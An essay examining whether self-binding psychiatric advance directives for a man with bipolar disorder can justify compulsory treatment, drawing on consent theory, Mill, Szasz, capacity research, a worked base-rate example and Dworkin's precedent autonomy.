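Taken literally, the first premise would rule out most surgery, because a patient under general anaesthetic cannot withdraw consent for several hours. Nobody thinks her consent lapses when she falls asleep. The obvious fix is to say that consent ends when a person withdraws it, not when she becomes unable to. That allows the surgeon to carry on, since the unconscious patient has not objected, but P's case is different because P is objecting.

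A closer comparison is a patient who is awake. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, whom Sun discusses, imagines someone who consents to surgery without anaesthetic and then, overcome by pain and fear, asks the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks the surgeon may continue, because the patient's state of mind makes the refusal defective. Sun thinks continuing would violate the patient, and compares the case with sex. If a woman agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and is then too afraid to go through with it, a partner who carries on rapes her. Sun is plainly right about that case. The surgical case seems less clear, since stopping halfway may leave the patient with an open wound.

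*Consent for anaesthesia 2017* (Yentis, Hartle and colleagues, 2017), a British professional guideline for anaesthetists, falls between these views. It says patients may withdraw consent at any time if they still have capacity, adequate information and freedom from coercion. Pain and illness do not necessarily take capacity away. A surgeon following this rule would have to stop for a patient who was in agony but understood what she was asking, but might not have to stop for one who was delirious.

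Research gives the first premise better support, since the rule that let J.S. withdraw protects all participants, whatever they signed at the start. But the rule is presumably so generous because research mainly serves other people, and nobody should be able to force someone to take part because they once agreed to. Treatment under P's directive, by contrast, is for P's own benefit. J.S. complicates this contrast because he also hoped to benefit from the research, and he lost that chance when the rule let him withdraw.

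With a birth plan, the later wish is for treatment. Suppose a woman writes that staff should refuse her an epidural, an injection of local anaesthetic near the roots of the spinal nerves, even if she begs for one, and in labour she does. Yentis and colleagues tell anaesthetists to presume that she has capacity and, if she does, to respect the new request. Burcher goes further in *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* (2013), holding that a woman's choices in labour, when clear, should supersede her earlier ones despite her reduced capacity. Burcher still accepts that labour alters the mind and that a birth plan can be a form of Ulysses contract.

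Some staff doubt that women in severe pain can weigh the risks. In *Maternity healthcare professionals’ experiences of supporting women in decision-making for labour* (2024), an anaesthetist describes trying to get consent from a woman screaming "just put it in!", and thinks that by then she would not have heard even a one-in-two risk of death. The 14 women interviewed for *Patient perception of consent processes for epidural analgesia in induction of labour* (2025) also said that pain and tiredness made the information less useful to them. Even so, few people would want staff to hold a woman to her birth plan.

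One reason to ignore the plan is that she may not have known what she was refusing. A mother quoted in *Qualitative exploration of women’s experiences of intramuscular pethidine or remifentanil patient-controlled analgesia* had been determined to avoid an epidural, had one, and approached her next birth "with an open mind". The case for ignoring the plan is weaker if the woman is in her third labour and wrote it because she regretted having epidurals in the first two, which puts her in much the same position as P.

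The birth plan also shows that people care about more than being able to revoke consent. Staff must put a needle in the woman's back to give the epidural but need only leave her alone to withhold it, so protection against unwanted touching cannot explain why her change of mind should count. Staff respect her present decision, whether it is a yes or a no, and the British rule makes that depend on capacity. If she loses capacity during labour, Yentis and colleagues tell staff to treat the plan as an advance decision and respect any refusal in it. Read literally, this means that a woman who has lost capacity and is screaming for an epidural does not get one if her plan refused it. English patients can therefore already bind themselves in advance, but only to refusals of treatment.

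The British rule supports a narrower premise, that a person who still has capacity can always withdraw consent. This premise applies to P's directive, because he wants doctors to use force when he may still have capacity, but not to directives that take effect only after the person has lost capacity. Sun would reject the narrower premise because, in her view, a refusal counts whether or not the person has capacity.

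But Sun accepts that overriding a refusal can sometimes be right. She imagines a woman who, while well, asks her family to get her treated if she ever becomes suicidal, and to have her committed to hospital over her objections if necessary. When that happens, she pleads with them not to commit her, and they do. Sun thinks they do the right thing overall but still infringe her bodily integrity, which is why their guilt is appropriate. Her objection therefore shows only that treatment over a refusal is not consensual. Something else may still justify it, as danger does in her example. P wants help before he is a danger to anyone, so if his signature does not count as consent, his doctors would need some other reason to act so early.

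Hallich (2024), in *Ulysses revisited*, accepts that a directive can justify force, but denies that this makes force the right choice. The directive authorises the doctor to treat and protects the doctor from blame and sanctions, but whether treatment was right depends on the patient's later consent. If P recovers and still objects, treating him was justified but wrong. If the doctor ignores the directive and P later approves of that, ignoring it was right. Hallich concludes that these directives should not be binding, morally or legally. However, the doctor has to decide before knowing whether the patient will consent. Sun's example of the nose also suggests that later approval proves little, although P, unlike that patient, asked for the treatment beforehand.

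### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

The second premise needs qualifying too, because a self-binding directive removes the power to withdraw only temporarily. Standing and Lawlor would let the person who wrote it cancel it whenever he is well. They describe two cases involving a man called Jack. In the first, Jack makes an appointment with his doctor to cancel his contract and explains why. In the second, the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped taking his medication, and Jack insists that he is fine. Only in the first case has Jack clearly changed his mind about the contract.

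Standing and Lawlor need this point to answer an argument from John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill asked why the law refuses to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself as a slave. He argued that we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and that a person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, and his remaining a slave is no evidence that he finds slavery endurable, since he cannot leave. Enforcing the sale would defeat the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

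Mill's point about evidence still applies to a binding as short as two weeks on a ward, even though this is not slavery and he accepted that ordinary life continually requires people to agree to particular limits on their freedom. While P is shouting at a locked door, his presence on the ward does not show that he is better off there. The evidence has to come afterwards, from what he does when he is well and free to cancel the directive. If he has been admitted under it three times and has kept it each time, that is good evidence, but his silence means very little if nobody has told him that he can cancel it.

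Mill was also wary of engagements much milder than slavery. He doubted that any engagement, except a contract about money, should leave people with no liberty at all to withdraw. He cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that engagements involving personal services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time. Mill's doubt counts against holding a lucid P to his word even for a fortnight.

In the same chapter, however, Mill lets a bystander seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. If harm is possible but not certain, the bystander should only warn the person, unless that person is a child, delirious, or "in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents proper reflection. Full-blown mania fits that description quite well, so Mill would apparently allow people to restrain a manic P whether or not he had signed anything.

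A directive meant to bind a patient briefly can also end up binding him for a long time. Standing and Lawlor would let the patient revoke it unless he was incompetent or "spiralling" (sliding towards a relapse), and doctors would judge whether he was either. If they treated every attempt to revoke the directive as a symptom, he could never revoke it. A fixed end date and a reviewer from outside the treating team would mostly prevent this. Without these safeguards, defenders of such directives would find the comparison with slavery harder to dismiss.

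### Szasz's psychiatric will

Thomas Szasz, the psychiatrist who wanted to abolish involuntary hospitalisation, was willing to enforce more than Mill was. In *Psychiatric Self-Defense*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, he proposed a "psychiatric will" modelled on the living will and on Jehovah's Witnesses' refusals of blood. People would write down their wishes while competent, and psychiatrists would follow them. Someone who feared psychosis could ask to be treated by force if it came, while someone who feared psychiatry could ask to be left alone whatever happened.

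Szasz's proposal has a weaker version, in which psychiatrists may coerce anyone who has not forbidden it in advance, and a stronger one, in which they may coerce only those who have asked for it. He preferred the stronger version but thought the weaker more likely to be accepted. People could also mix their instructions, for example by accepting forced admission but forbidding drugs. Latha describes Szasz as wanting directives to preclude treatment, but omits that his scheme also let people authorise it in advance.

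Szasz saw the psychiatric will as a contract protecting both sides, because psychiatrists could be sued both for confining patients and for failing to confine them. He complained elsewhere that psychiatrists refused to make contracts with their patients. He accepted that some people would choose their own "temporary (or not-so-temporary)" psychiatric "enslavement", whereas Mill's argument allows only the temporary kind.

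Szasz is an odd person to defend this. If mental illness is a myth, as he believed, then a man who refuses treatment in a crisis is as responsible for his decisions as he was when he signed, and it is hard to see why his earlier signature should override his refusal. Szasz seems to have designed the will for people who disagreed with him. He thought most people believed that the insane cannot competently accept or reject treatment, so he wanted a mechanism that worked even on that assumption.

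Activists in Berlin took up the idea in the 1980s. Lehmann (1994), in *Formal Previous-Consent and Previous-Rejection of Psychiatric Drugs and Electroshock*, describes their 12-page form, which cost 5 Deutschmarks. One clause invalidated anything the signer later agreed to inside a psychiatric institution, because the activists feared that staff would extort consent. They were unsure that a judge would uphold the clause, and advised people not to seek compensation in cases that depended on it. Lehmann (2014) reports that the campaign for legal protection of advance directives in Germany took nearly 25 years.

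### Requests and refusals

A single self-binding directive can request some interventions and refuse others (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). Suppose P's directive asks for early admission and refuses a drug that once made him ill. Staff admit him on the basis of the directive, then give him the drug because they think it would help. If the directive has authority because P was competent when he signed it, this is inconsistent, since he gave both instructions at the same time. Staff who follow only the instruction they agree with are acting on their own judgement while citing his directive to justify it.

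Anyone who treats an advance refusal of treatment differently from an advance request for it may have a good reason, for instance if respecting the refusal would put other patients in danger. But they must be willing to accept the same reason for overriding a request, and it must not single out people with a psychiatric history. Nancy Hargrave successfully challenged a Vermont law that did so.

The law more often takes the opposite position. According to Yentis and colleagues, a valid advance refusal binds doctors in England, but an advance decision cannot compel them to provide a particular treatment. Sun argues that wrongly acting on someone's body is worse than wrongly holding back, so people who are unsure should hold back. The argument for Germany's similar rule is close to this.

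Standing and Lawlor agree that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but they deny that this excuses a doctor who ignores a patient's directive. They imagine a father who wants his baby dead and lets her starve because he thinks this less bad than smothering her. They argue that it is just as bad because she depends on him. A doctor has a duty of care to a vulnerable patient who predicted this situation in writing, so they regard ignoring the directive as a form of neglect. They admit that this argument alone shows only that the two wrongs are comparable, not which one to avoid. To decide between them, they point to the length and severity of a full relapse compared with a brief early intervention.

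Part of the dispute can be resolved by separating P's request for a service, such as a bed, from his permission to use force. No patient can insist on a bed that does not exist or a drug that no doctor thinks suitable, so it is consistent to enforce P's refusals strictly while treating his requests for services only as requests. His permission is different, because if he was competent to forbid a drug in advance, he was also competent to permit one.

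An opponent who still says that P's later "no" cancels the permission should explain why a later "yes" from the same manic man would not cancel his refusal. Sun would answer that the standard should be high for giving consent and low for revoking it. But she also thinks it would be wrong to deny life-saving treatment to a woman with dementia who refused it in a directive and now wants it, so even on her view a later "yes" sometimes counts. Where her asymmetry does apply, it resolves every doubt in favour of leaving P alone, which is what he complains about.

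### Pressure at signing

All of this assumes that P signs freely. His family might tell him he can't come home unless he signs, or a hospital might refuse to discharge him until he does. Coercion invalidates ordinary consent too, but a person pressured into ordinary consent can withdraw it once the pressure ends. P can cancel his directive only while he is well, and if he depends on his family, the pressure may continue throughout that time.

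Not all pressure is wrongful. P's children are entitled to tell him how his episodes affect them, and even that they cannot live with him untreated. Making his signature a condition of discharge is more troubling. If P has a legal right to leave, the hospital is demanding his signature in return for something he is already entitled to. If the hospital could lawfully keep him, signing gets him released earlier, which looks more like a bargain, but he is bargaining with the people who decide whether he can leave.

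The usual reply is to bring in independent witnesses. Mill observed that the law requires signatures and witnesses for some contracts so that, in a later dispute, there is proof that nothing made the contract invalid. He called this "preappointed evidence", a phrase he took from Jeremy Bentham. Vermont's independent explainer provides such evidence for its directives. Yentis and colleagues advise anaesthetists who suspect coercion by relatives to speak to the patient alone, and warn that a doctor's enthusiasm can also feel coercive to a vulnerable patient.

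Standing and Lawlor add that the patient must start the process himself, must have relapsed before, and may commit himself only to treatments he has already tried and found effective. They say a trustworthy third party should help draft the contract, a medical-legal body should approve it, and the patient should review it frequently. They also adapt a safeguard from Dresser, under which the patient could state how much physical restraint he is willing to undergo, and staff would have to abandon the contract rather than exceed that limit.

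These measures would catch crude coercion, but a witness sees P for perhaps half an hour. She can find out whether he understands the document but not what his daughter said to him on the way there. He also has a reason to hide any pressure, because if he admits to it he could lose whatever his family or the hospital offered in return. He can easily meet the requirement to start the process himself even if somebody has told him to start it.

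A witness also cannot do much about a poor set of options. Lehmann, a campaigner deeply hostile to psychiatry, describes contracts in which German psychiatrists let patients rank confinement, forced drugs, physical restraint and isolation in order of preference. A patient could fill in such a form freely and still never have had the chance to reject all four. Having P sign some months after discharge, and asking P again in private a few months later, would remove the hospital's leverage and some of the family's, but it would not help someone whose family keeps pressuring them.

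## Decision-making capacity and the moment a directive takes effect

Even if P signs his directive without pressure, months after leaving hospital, someone still has to decide on which day it takes effect. In the first days of an episode, he can still explain why he does not want treatment. A few weeks later, when strangers are emptying his flat, few people would think him able to decide about treatment, but by then his doctors can usually detain him under ordinary mental health law, with or without a directive. In the Netherlands, staff can also treat a person over his objections, and even against his advance directive, once his illness creates a risk of serious harm and the other legal criteria hold, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*.

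A self-binding directive is most useful between the first signs of an episode and the point at which ordinary powers apply, but the person who wrote it may still have capacity during that time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports that the main concern about these documents is how to be sure the person has really lost capacity when a directive takes effect early. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an interview study in the Netherlands, patients and professionals counted timely intervention among the benefits and the difficulty of deciding when to activate a directive among the risks.

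The problem is more serious if P becomes dangerous enough to detain before he loses capacity. Any refusal he makes between those two points is competent, so the directive must either override it or do nothing. If he loses capacity well before he becomes that dangerous, the directive can take effect in between without overriding a competent man.

### What mania does to judgement

There is good evidence that people in full-blown mania have usually lost capacity. Gergel and Owen cite a study that used clinical interviews and a structured assessment to test capacity in patients on a psychiatric ward. Of those admitted with mania, 97% had an impaired capacity to decide about treatment, including patients who had not been formally detained. People often regain capacity in about a month.

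Patients on general medical wards who lack capacity mostly have trouble with memory, reasoning or other cognitive abilities. In mania the main problem is the loss of insight that P describes, so an assessor who tests only his memory and logic will probably conclude that he has capacity. Gergel and Owen also warn against treating every shift within an episode as a change in capacity. For example, if P agrees on Tuesday that he is ill and denies it on Wednesday, he was probably manic on both days.

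However, the 97% figure is little guide to P's first week, because people on a ward with mania are mostly well into an episode. Capacity is usually lost gradually, so it is hard to name the moment it goes. Gergel and Owen describe research on capacity in mania as in its infancy, and they want better tools for assessing hypomania, the milder state that comes before and after mania. They report that assessors agree very well in settings where mania is common, but two psychiatrists with the same training could agree and both be wrong.

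### Three activation conditions

The simplest activation condition is a clinical finding of incapacity, which Vermont requires for its override provision. If the clinicians are right, nobody with capacity has treatment forced on him under his directive. But the condition gives them no particular reason to examine P until something has gone wrong. If they examine him early, they see him at his most persuasive and have only a general standard to judge him by.

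A list of behaviours, written by the person making the directive, avoids both difficulties. Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive that a woman with bipolar disorder made under the pre-2020 law. It authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, neglecting herself to the point of smelling of urine, and a "basic rejecting attitude". The example comes from *Choosing to limit choice* (Berghmans and van der Zanden, 2012). Berghmans and van der Zanden support self-binding but argue that too many detailed rules threaten the patient empowerment that self-binding is supposed to bring.

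Family members can see these signs, and nobody has to judge what is going on in her mind. But most of them also occur in ordinary life. Suppose she gets a bonus at work, spends more than usual and invites some friends to dinner. Those might be two signs, and if she objects when staff arrive to take her to hospital, that might count as a third. The old Dutch law surrounded such directives with procedural safeguards, and the current one requires a judge, but Gergel and Owen complain that the Dutch model did not appear to involve assessing whether she could still decide for herself.

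Their own proposal combines the two conditions. While P is well, someone confirms that he has capacity and is choosing freely, and a clinician who knows his history recommends the treatments he is agreeing to. P then lists the behaviours that have marked the start of his past episodes, such as fast speech, grandiosity, travelling and talking about philosophical questions. He can also say how many of them must appear before the directive takes effect.

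When a patient shows enough of the warning signs listed in his directive, his team offers him the treatment it specifies. If he refuses, or agrees but does not take it, they must assess his capacity at once, using what he wrote as evidence. If he lacks capacity, they detain and treat him as the directive sets out, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A tribunal or court oversees this in the usual way. The patient may also suggest how long treatment should last and which signs would show that he had recovered, but these suggestions are not binding. Somebody should be accountable if the team ignores the directive altogether. If the patient has capacity, he can refuse treatment and revoke the whole directive.

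The directive changes the capacity test as well as its timing. Early in an episode, P's opinions may be consistent with each other. He feels marvellous, wants to travel, and sees no reason to take a drug that would slow him down. An assessor who has only that conversation may find nothing wrong with his reasoning. If she also has the directive, she can compare what he says now with what he said he cared about when he was well, and ask why he has stopped worrying about his children and his belongings.

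This invites the objection that the test is circular. P wrote that philosophical talk shows he is getting ill, so when he talks philosophy the assessors take it as evidence that he is ill. If he had simply joined a reading group, he would have trouble convincing them that he was well. Gergel and Owen answer that the behaviours can only prompt an assessment and cannot settle it. That is a real difference from the Dutch example, but it depends on assessors being willing to conclude that P's warning signs were a false alarm.

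The combined condition also gives P slightly less than some writers think a Ulysses contract must offer. Gergel and Owen quote the legal writer Gallagher, who thinks the whole point is that the directive stays irrevocable even while its author is "technically competent". P more cautiously asks for compulsory treatment "even if I seem to still have some control", which suggests he thinks he will already have lost control and others will fail to notice. If he is right, the combined condition could give him nearly everything he wants.

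Recent work has mostly moved towards "capacity-sensitive" directives. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles and called for pilot projects with directives of this kind, backed by safeguards that include independent review. Difficulties in assessing capacity were among the reasons it found against using self-binding directives at all. According to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* (2023), some critics fear that a person may not be well when writing a directive, and others that staff may wrongly judge a patient in hospital to lack capacity.

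### An invented example of how tests go wrong

How often such mistakes would happen depends on the proportion of people assessed who lack capacity, as well as on the quality of the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clinicians assess 1,000 people who have self-binding directives and are refusing treatment, of whom 100 lack capacity and 900 have it. The test correctly identifies 90 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 45 of the 900, an error rate of only 5%.

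The clinicians override 135 people, 45 of whom could decide for themselves. One override in three is a mistake, even though the test is right for 945 of the 1,000 people. People with capacity outnumber the others nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces many mistaken overrides.

Requiring a second assessor to confirm incapacity makes mistaken findings much less common. If the two assessors' errors are independent, the second confirms 90% of the first's 90 correct findings, which is 81, and 5% of the 45 mistaken ones, which is about two. But their errors probably aren't independent, because they read the same notes, hear the same family and often meet the patient on the same day. The third row of the table is based on the assumption that the second assessor confirms 85 of the 90 correct findings and 15 of the 45 mistaken ones.

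| Rule | People without capacity whom staff treat (of 100) | People with capacity whom staff override (of 900) | Share of overrides that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Two must agree, with independent mistakes | 81 | about 2 | about 3% |
| Two must agree, with partly shared mistakes | 85 | 15 | 15% |
| Either is enough, with independent mistakes | 99 | about 88 | about 47% |

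The rule in the last row suits someone who fears a missed episode more than anything else. It leaves only one person who lacks capacity untreated, but almost half of its overrides are mistaken.

Requiring agreement also delays treatment. Suppose the second assessment takes two days, the limit Washington sets for a first finding on capacity. The 81 people whom both assessors correctly identify as lacking capacity would wait a combined 162 days while ill. Another nine, whom the first assessor identified and the second missed, would go untreated until they were much worse. If that took three weeks each, it would add 189 days, for a total of 351. But requiring agreement spares about 43 people with capacity from detention. If staff would have held each of them for ten days, that prevents about 430 days on a ward.

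These two totals are so close that the answer depends on how bad each kind of day is. P would say a day on which strangers carry off his furniture is worse than a day on a ward, but someone who has never had a manic episode might disagree. A longer wait would settle the comparison the other way. If the check took four weeks, as a Dutch court authorisation can, the 81 people alone would wait 2,268 days. The delay might also lengthen the detention that follows. Matthé Scholten of Ruhr University Bochum thinks people are likely to spend less time in hospital if staff admit them at the start of a crisis instead of waiting for a major one.

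The other way to reduce mistakes is to be more selective about whom to assess, and this is the best argument for the combined condition. Suppose clinicians assess only people who show the warning signs listed in their own directives, and half of these people have lost capacity. In 1,000 assessments, the same test correctly identifies 450 of the 500 who have lost capacity and wrongly flags 25 of the other 500. About one override in 19 is then a mistake, compared with one in three, and nobody has to wait for a second opinion. If clinicians assess only patients already on a ward with mania, 97% of whom have impaired capacity, fewer than one override in 500 is a mistake, but by then the period the directive was meant to cover has passed.

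All of this assumes that the test is as accurate in the first week as it is later. It may well be less accurate early on, when the signs are faint and the patient is still good at explaining them away.

### Overriding a refusal by someone who has capacity

Some defenders of self-binding directives would be less troubled by these mistakes, because they think a directive can outweigh even a competent refusal. In *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment* (2014), Bielby calls such arrangements "competence-insensitive" and thinks there are compelling reasons to take them seriously. But Bielby also cites an English judge who held in 2003 that a condition making an advance directive irrevocable is void, and concludes that the courts would probably treat a competence-insensitive arrangement as unlawful.

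Most writers think binding someone is justified by a period of impaired judgement that the person can foresee. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* therefore rejects Ulysses contracts for recipients of animal organs who agree in advance to infection controls, because the procedure isn't expected to impair their judgement. Standing and Lawlor accept that impairment matters but deny that it must be severe enough for the person to fail a capacity test. They focus on people who are "spiralling" towards a relapse and can often still pass, and they offer four arguments to be weighed together.

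The first argument is that competence comes in degrees. A person can become more or less competent, just as a guitarist can, and a threshold of competence has to be a point on a scale. If a patient is less competent when he refuses treatment than he was when he signed the directive, that is a reason to prefer the directive to the refusal, even if he is above the usual threshold both times. Alternatively, the threshold could be higher for somebody with a directive and a history of relapse.

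They illustrate this with Odysseus. Under the spell of the song, he could tell an assessor that everyone who has tried to reach the Sirens has died on the rocks, but that this shows only that the attempt is very risky. He could add that he would like to be the first to succeed and cannot think of a better death. He understands the facts, reasons from them and communicates a choice, so he might pass the assessment, yet hardly anyone thinks the crew should untie him.

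The example is effective against a test that checks only for clear reasoning. Gergel and Owen could reply that such a test is poor, because an assessor should look for exactly the sort of change Odysseus shows when he suddenly loses interest in the voyage home. It is also awkward to base a rule on degrees of competence. Most people are sharper on some days than on others, and nobody thinks that a decision made after a good night's sleep should bind them when they are tired. Standing and Lawlor would say that the directive and the history of relapse make the difference, but then the drop in competence is only part of the justification. Bielby points out that in England a variable standard would also conflict with Parliament's single test of capacity, under which people may make competent decisions that are unwise.

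The second argument starts from the surgeon Atul Gawande's observation that doctors treating dying patients concentrate on prolonging life and overlook what makes it meaningful to the patients, such as their relationships and principles. Standing and Lawlor think doctors should also consider what a patient finds meaningful when the patient has made two conflicting decisions, and ask which decision fits better with it. The answer is easy in P's case, because he cares about his children and his music, and his episodes damage both parts of his life.

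Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* helps explain why this argument is attractive. On the usual account, concern for a patient's autonomy arises only if he has capacity. But autonomy can mean authenticity, or whether a choice is consistent with the person's commitments. P might have capacity while spiralling and still make a choice that has very little to do with his commitments.

The third argument is that the interference is temporary. Standing and Lawlor borrow Gerald Dworkin's version of Mill's bridge example, in which a bystander holds a man back only until it is clear that he knows the bridge is unsafe. Similarly, doctors who cannot tell whether P is spiralling or has really changed his mind may treat him first and discuss afterwards whether to keep the directive.

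The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the bystander lets go as soon as the man has answered the question. P's doctors would keep holding him after he answered, because they did not trust the answer, and would give him drugs in the meantime. Standing and Lawlor offer a way to check the answer. They take from Spellecy the idea that a plan, unlike a passing desire, resists change, so a genuine change of mind requires rationally reconsidering the plan. An investigator should look for signs that P has reconsidered his reasons for signing, not at whether the new decision is a good one. This would help a patient who had been having doubts for months, but not one who first saw the force of an objection on the day staff came for him, which is when many people would first think hard about it.

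The fourth is their argument that ignoring a vulnerable patient's directive is a form of neglect. This argument needs evidence that early intervention spares the patient something worse, and Standing and Lawlor cite research suggesting that recovery is shorter and less intense after early intervention than after a relapse. Their whole case therefore depends on a medical prediction, and it would be weaker for an illness in which early compulsory treatment did not help.

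The philosopher J. K. Davis offered another justification in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses is Competent to Refuse* (2008). Davis argues that people exercise autonomy over time, by shaping lives whose consequences they will have to live with. On this view, doctors can respect a patient's autonomy while refusing his current wishes. As Gergel and Owen describe the position, P's wishes when well have authority during an episode because they are the dominant ones across his life as a whole.

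This fits P well, since his episodes last a few months each and he has held the same view of them for years. But dominance can't depend only on how long someone has held a wish, because then no change of mind could count at first. A monk who had wanted to stay in his order for thirty years, and decided last week to leave, would be held to his old wish. Davis's idea also has to include what the person will want once the consequences arrive. *Consent in flux* discusses people who agree to have a brain implant removed at the end of a study and then, after living with it, want to keep it. Such a person might hold the later wish for the rest of her life, so an account of autonomy based on her whole life could well favour it. P's doctors have much better evidence about what he will want next month, because he has come out of about twenty episodes and regretted the late treatment.

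### Borderline personality disorder

People with borderline personality disorder have intense emotions and rapid changes of mood, and often harm themselves in a crisis. In Stockholm, Lundahl and colleagues found that some of them arrive at a psychiatric emergency unit and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they do not trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses once admitted. Most of the psychiatrists in their studies recognised the situation, although Swedish law does not provide for admission on this basis.

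The request sounds much like P's. The patient knows the danger, doubts her ability to resist it and asks someone else to hold her to her present decision. At least two of Standing and Lawlor's arguments would also apply to her. She is probably less competent at the height of a crisis than when calm, and staying alive presumably matters to most of what she finds meaningful.

Lundahl and colleagues nevertheless argue that doctors should refuse. They accept compulsory care for people who lack capacity and would benefit from it, but they think both conditions are in doubt here. Patients with this disorder usually have insight into their problems and can reason about them, even in a crisis. Strong impulses and changeable motivation do not amount to incapacity. Doctors must also presume capacity unless they can show otherwise, and must not lower their estimate of it because they dislike a decision's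 possible consequences. This contradicts Lawlor, who thinks the threshold for capacity can depend partly on how serious the consequences are.

The benefit is uncertain too. British guidelines warn that taking over responsibility in a crisis can undermine a patient's limited ability to look after herself. If threatening suicide gets her admitted, she may also learn to do it again. Lundahl and colleagues add that emergency room visits and earlier admissions are associated with a higher risk of later suicide. This is weak evidence, because the patients at greatest risk are likely to use those services most, and the studies did not look specifically at compulsory care for this group. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether a detention lasting only until the next day has all these effects. Uncertainty is enough for their argument, however, because they hold that doctors may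 not detain a competent person for a doubtful benefit.

Lundahl and colleagues are equally doubtful about authenticity. They argue that people change their minds, and that a destructive wish can be as much a person's own as a sensible one. They suspect that doctors first decide which wish has the better consequences and then declare it to be what the patient "really" wants. Some writers argue instead that brain processes control a patient in crisis and deprive her of free will. Lundahl and colleagues reply that if this were true of her, it would be true of everyone, and would justify locking up healthy people for their own good.

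Their argument shows that a sincere advance request is not enough to justify force, but not that P's request should fail. Lundahl and colleagues take no general position on other diagnoses, and they allow that self-binding might be acceptable where episodes take away capacity, giving mania as an example. P can point to ward studies in which nearly everyone with mania had impaired capacity, and to treatment that has ended his own episodes before. He is also stable for long periods between episodes, whereas a patient whose feelings change within hours may have no settled view for Davis to favour.

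Applied strictly, though, their rule would still exclude P in the first days of an episode, when there is real doubt about whether he has lost capacity. No assessment removes all doubt, so anyone who accepts directives for mania but not for borderline personality disorder has to say how many mistaken overrides are tolerable. One in three seems much harder to defend than one in 19.

### The UN committee's objection

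The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the disability convention, would reject all three activation conditions if they led to force. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) distinguishes mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights. Mental capacity varies between people, but everyone has full legal capacity, and the committee reads the convention as forbidding states to take it away because a person's decision-making skills are poor.

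That rules out the tests used in all the capacity-based arrangements. The committee objects that states apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests assume an assessor can accurately judge "the inner-workings of the human mind". The invented example gives the second objection some support, since even a good test produced many wrong results when most of the people taking it had capacity. The committee wants states to provide support with decisions instead. It also calls on them to respect people's decisions "at all times, including in crisis situations", and to abolish forced treatment, which it regards as ineffective and a violation of several rights.

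It has held to this position. In 2025 it cited the general comment in recommendations to North Korea about guardianship laws (collected in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

Gergel and Owen reply that a person's standing as a holder of rights never fluctuates, and that someone who is manic keeps all his human rights even while his sense of himself is disrupted. The committee could agree with that and still object, because it defines legal capacity as both holding rights and acting on them, and says the two cannot be separated. Compulsory treatment takes away the capacity to act on those rights, at least for a time.

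P's request is a harder challenge, because he knows what compulsory treatment is like and still asks for it. In Gergel and Owen's version he would also ask for the capacity test, because it protects him from force while he can still decide. Most people who answered a survey run with the charity Bipolar UK also endorsed self-binding directives. When P writes his directive, he exercises the legal capacity that the committee wants to protect, and a state that refuses to give the directive any effect overrides a decision he made about his own life.

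The committee does support advance planning. It holds that the person who writes a directive should decide when it takes effect and when it ends, and that this should not depend on a finding of incapacity. Read alone, that seems similar to the Dutch woman's list of eight signs, which would permit force against someone who still had capacity. But the committee describes advance planning as a way of making one's wishes known when one may be unable to communicate them, and P communicates his very clearly when manic. If his refusal in a crisis must always prevail, he can choose when his directive takes effect, but he can also end it the same day by refusing.

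## Whether the earlier self has authority over the later one

Suppose assessors find that P has lost capacity. His refusal then no longer determines his treatment, but it doesn't follow that his directive does. His doctors could set both wishes aside and do whatever they think best. They might well choose similar treatment, but start it later than he asked or use the drug he had ruled out. Anyone who thinks they should follow the directive has to explain why a wish P wrote down last spring should determine his treatment when he now rejects it.

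The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the ranking that the law usually applies. If a patient has left a directive, doctors should follow it. If not, a surrogate should try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and should fall back on the patient's general interests only if that is impossible. The ranking suits the permanently unconscious patients for whom lawyers first developed these directives, because they have no present wishes, but it suits people with dementia or mania less well, because their present wishes often conflict with their earlier ones.

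### Precedent autonomy

Precedent autonomy is the claim that a person's earlier competent wishes keep their authority after the person can no longer decide competently. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended it in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using one argument about autonomy and another about welfare. The argument about autonomy runs roughly as follows:

1. Competent people have a right to run their lives by their own values, even when this is bad for them.
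2. The right covers decisions about how others should treat them later, when they can no longer run their lives.
3. Someone who has lost the capacity for autonomy cannot make a new decision of the kind this right protects.
4. So the earlier decision stands, and others should follow it.

Sergeant writes in *The problem of value change* (2024) that Dworkin valued autonomy because it lets people express their own character in how they live, whether or not they choose well. This view explains why we let adults smoke when they know the risks.

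The third premise requires a greater loss of capacity than the laws on directives do. Dworkin thought the person must have lost the general ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self", and that failing a capacity test for one complicated medical decision was not enough. A manic P may fail the test for deciding about hospital admission and still act from conviction when he preaches in the street. To apply Dworkin's argument to him, someone has to show that the conviction is not genuinely his.

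Dworkin's argument about welfare depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels. *Eudaimonia and well-being* gives the example of the warmth of a heater on a cold day. Critical interests concern whether what one values comes about, and they determine whether a life is good as a whole. A parent has a critical interest in a child doing well, even in ways the parent never hears about. Dworkin held that critical interests matter more, that they survive when a person can no longer think about them, and that the person judged them best while competent. If he was right, following a directive is usually better for the patient as well as more respectful.

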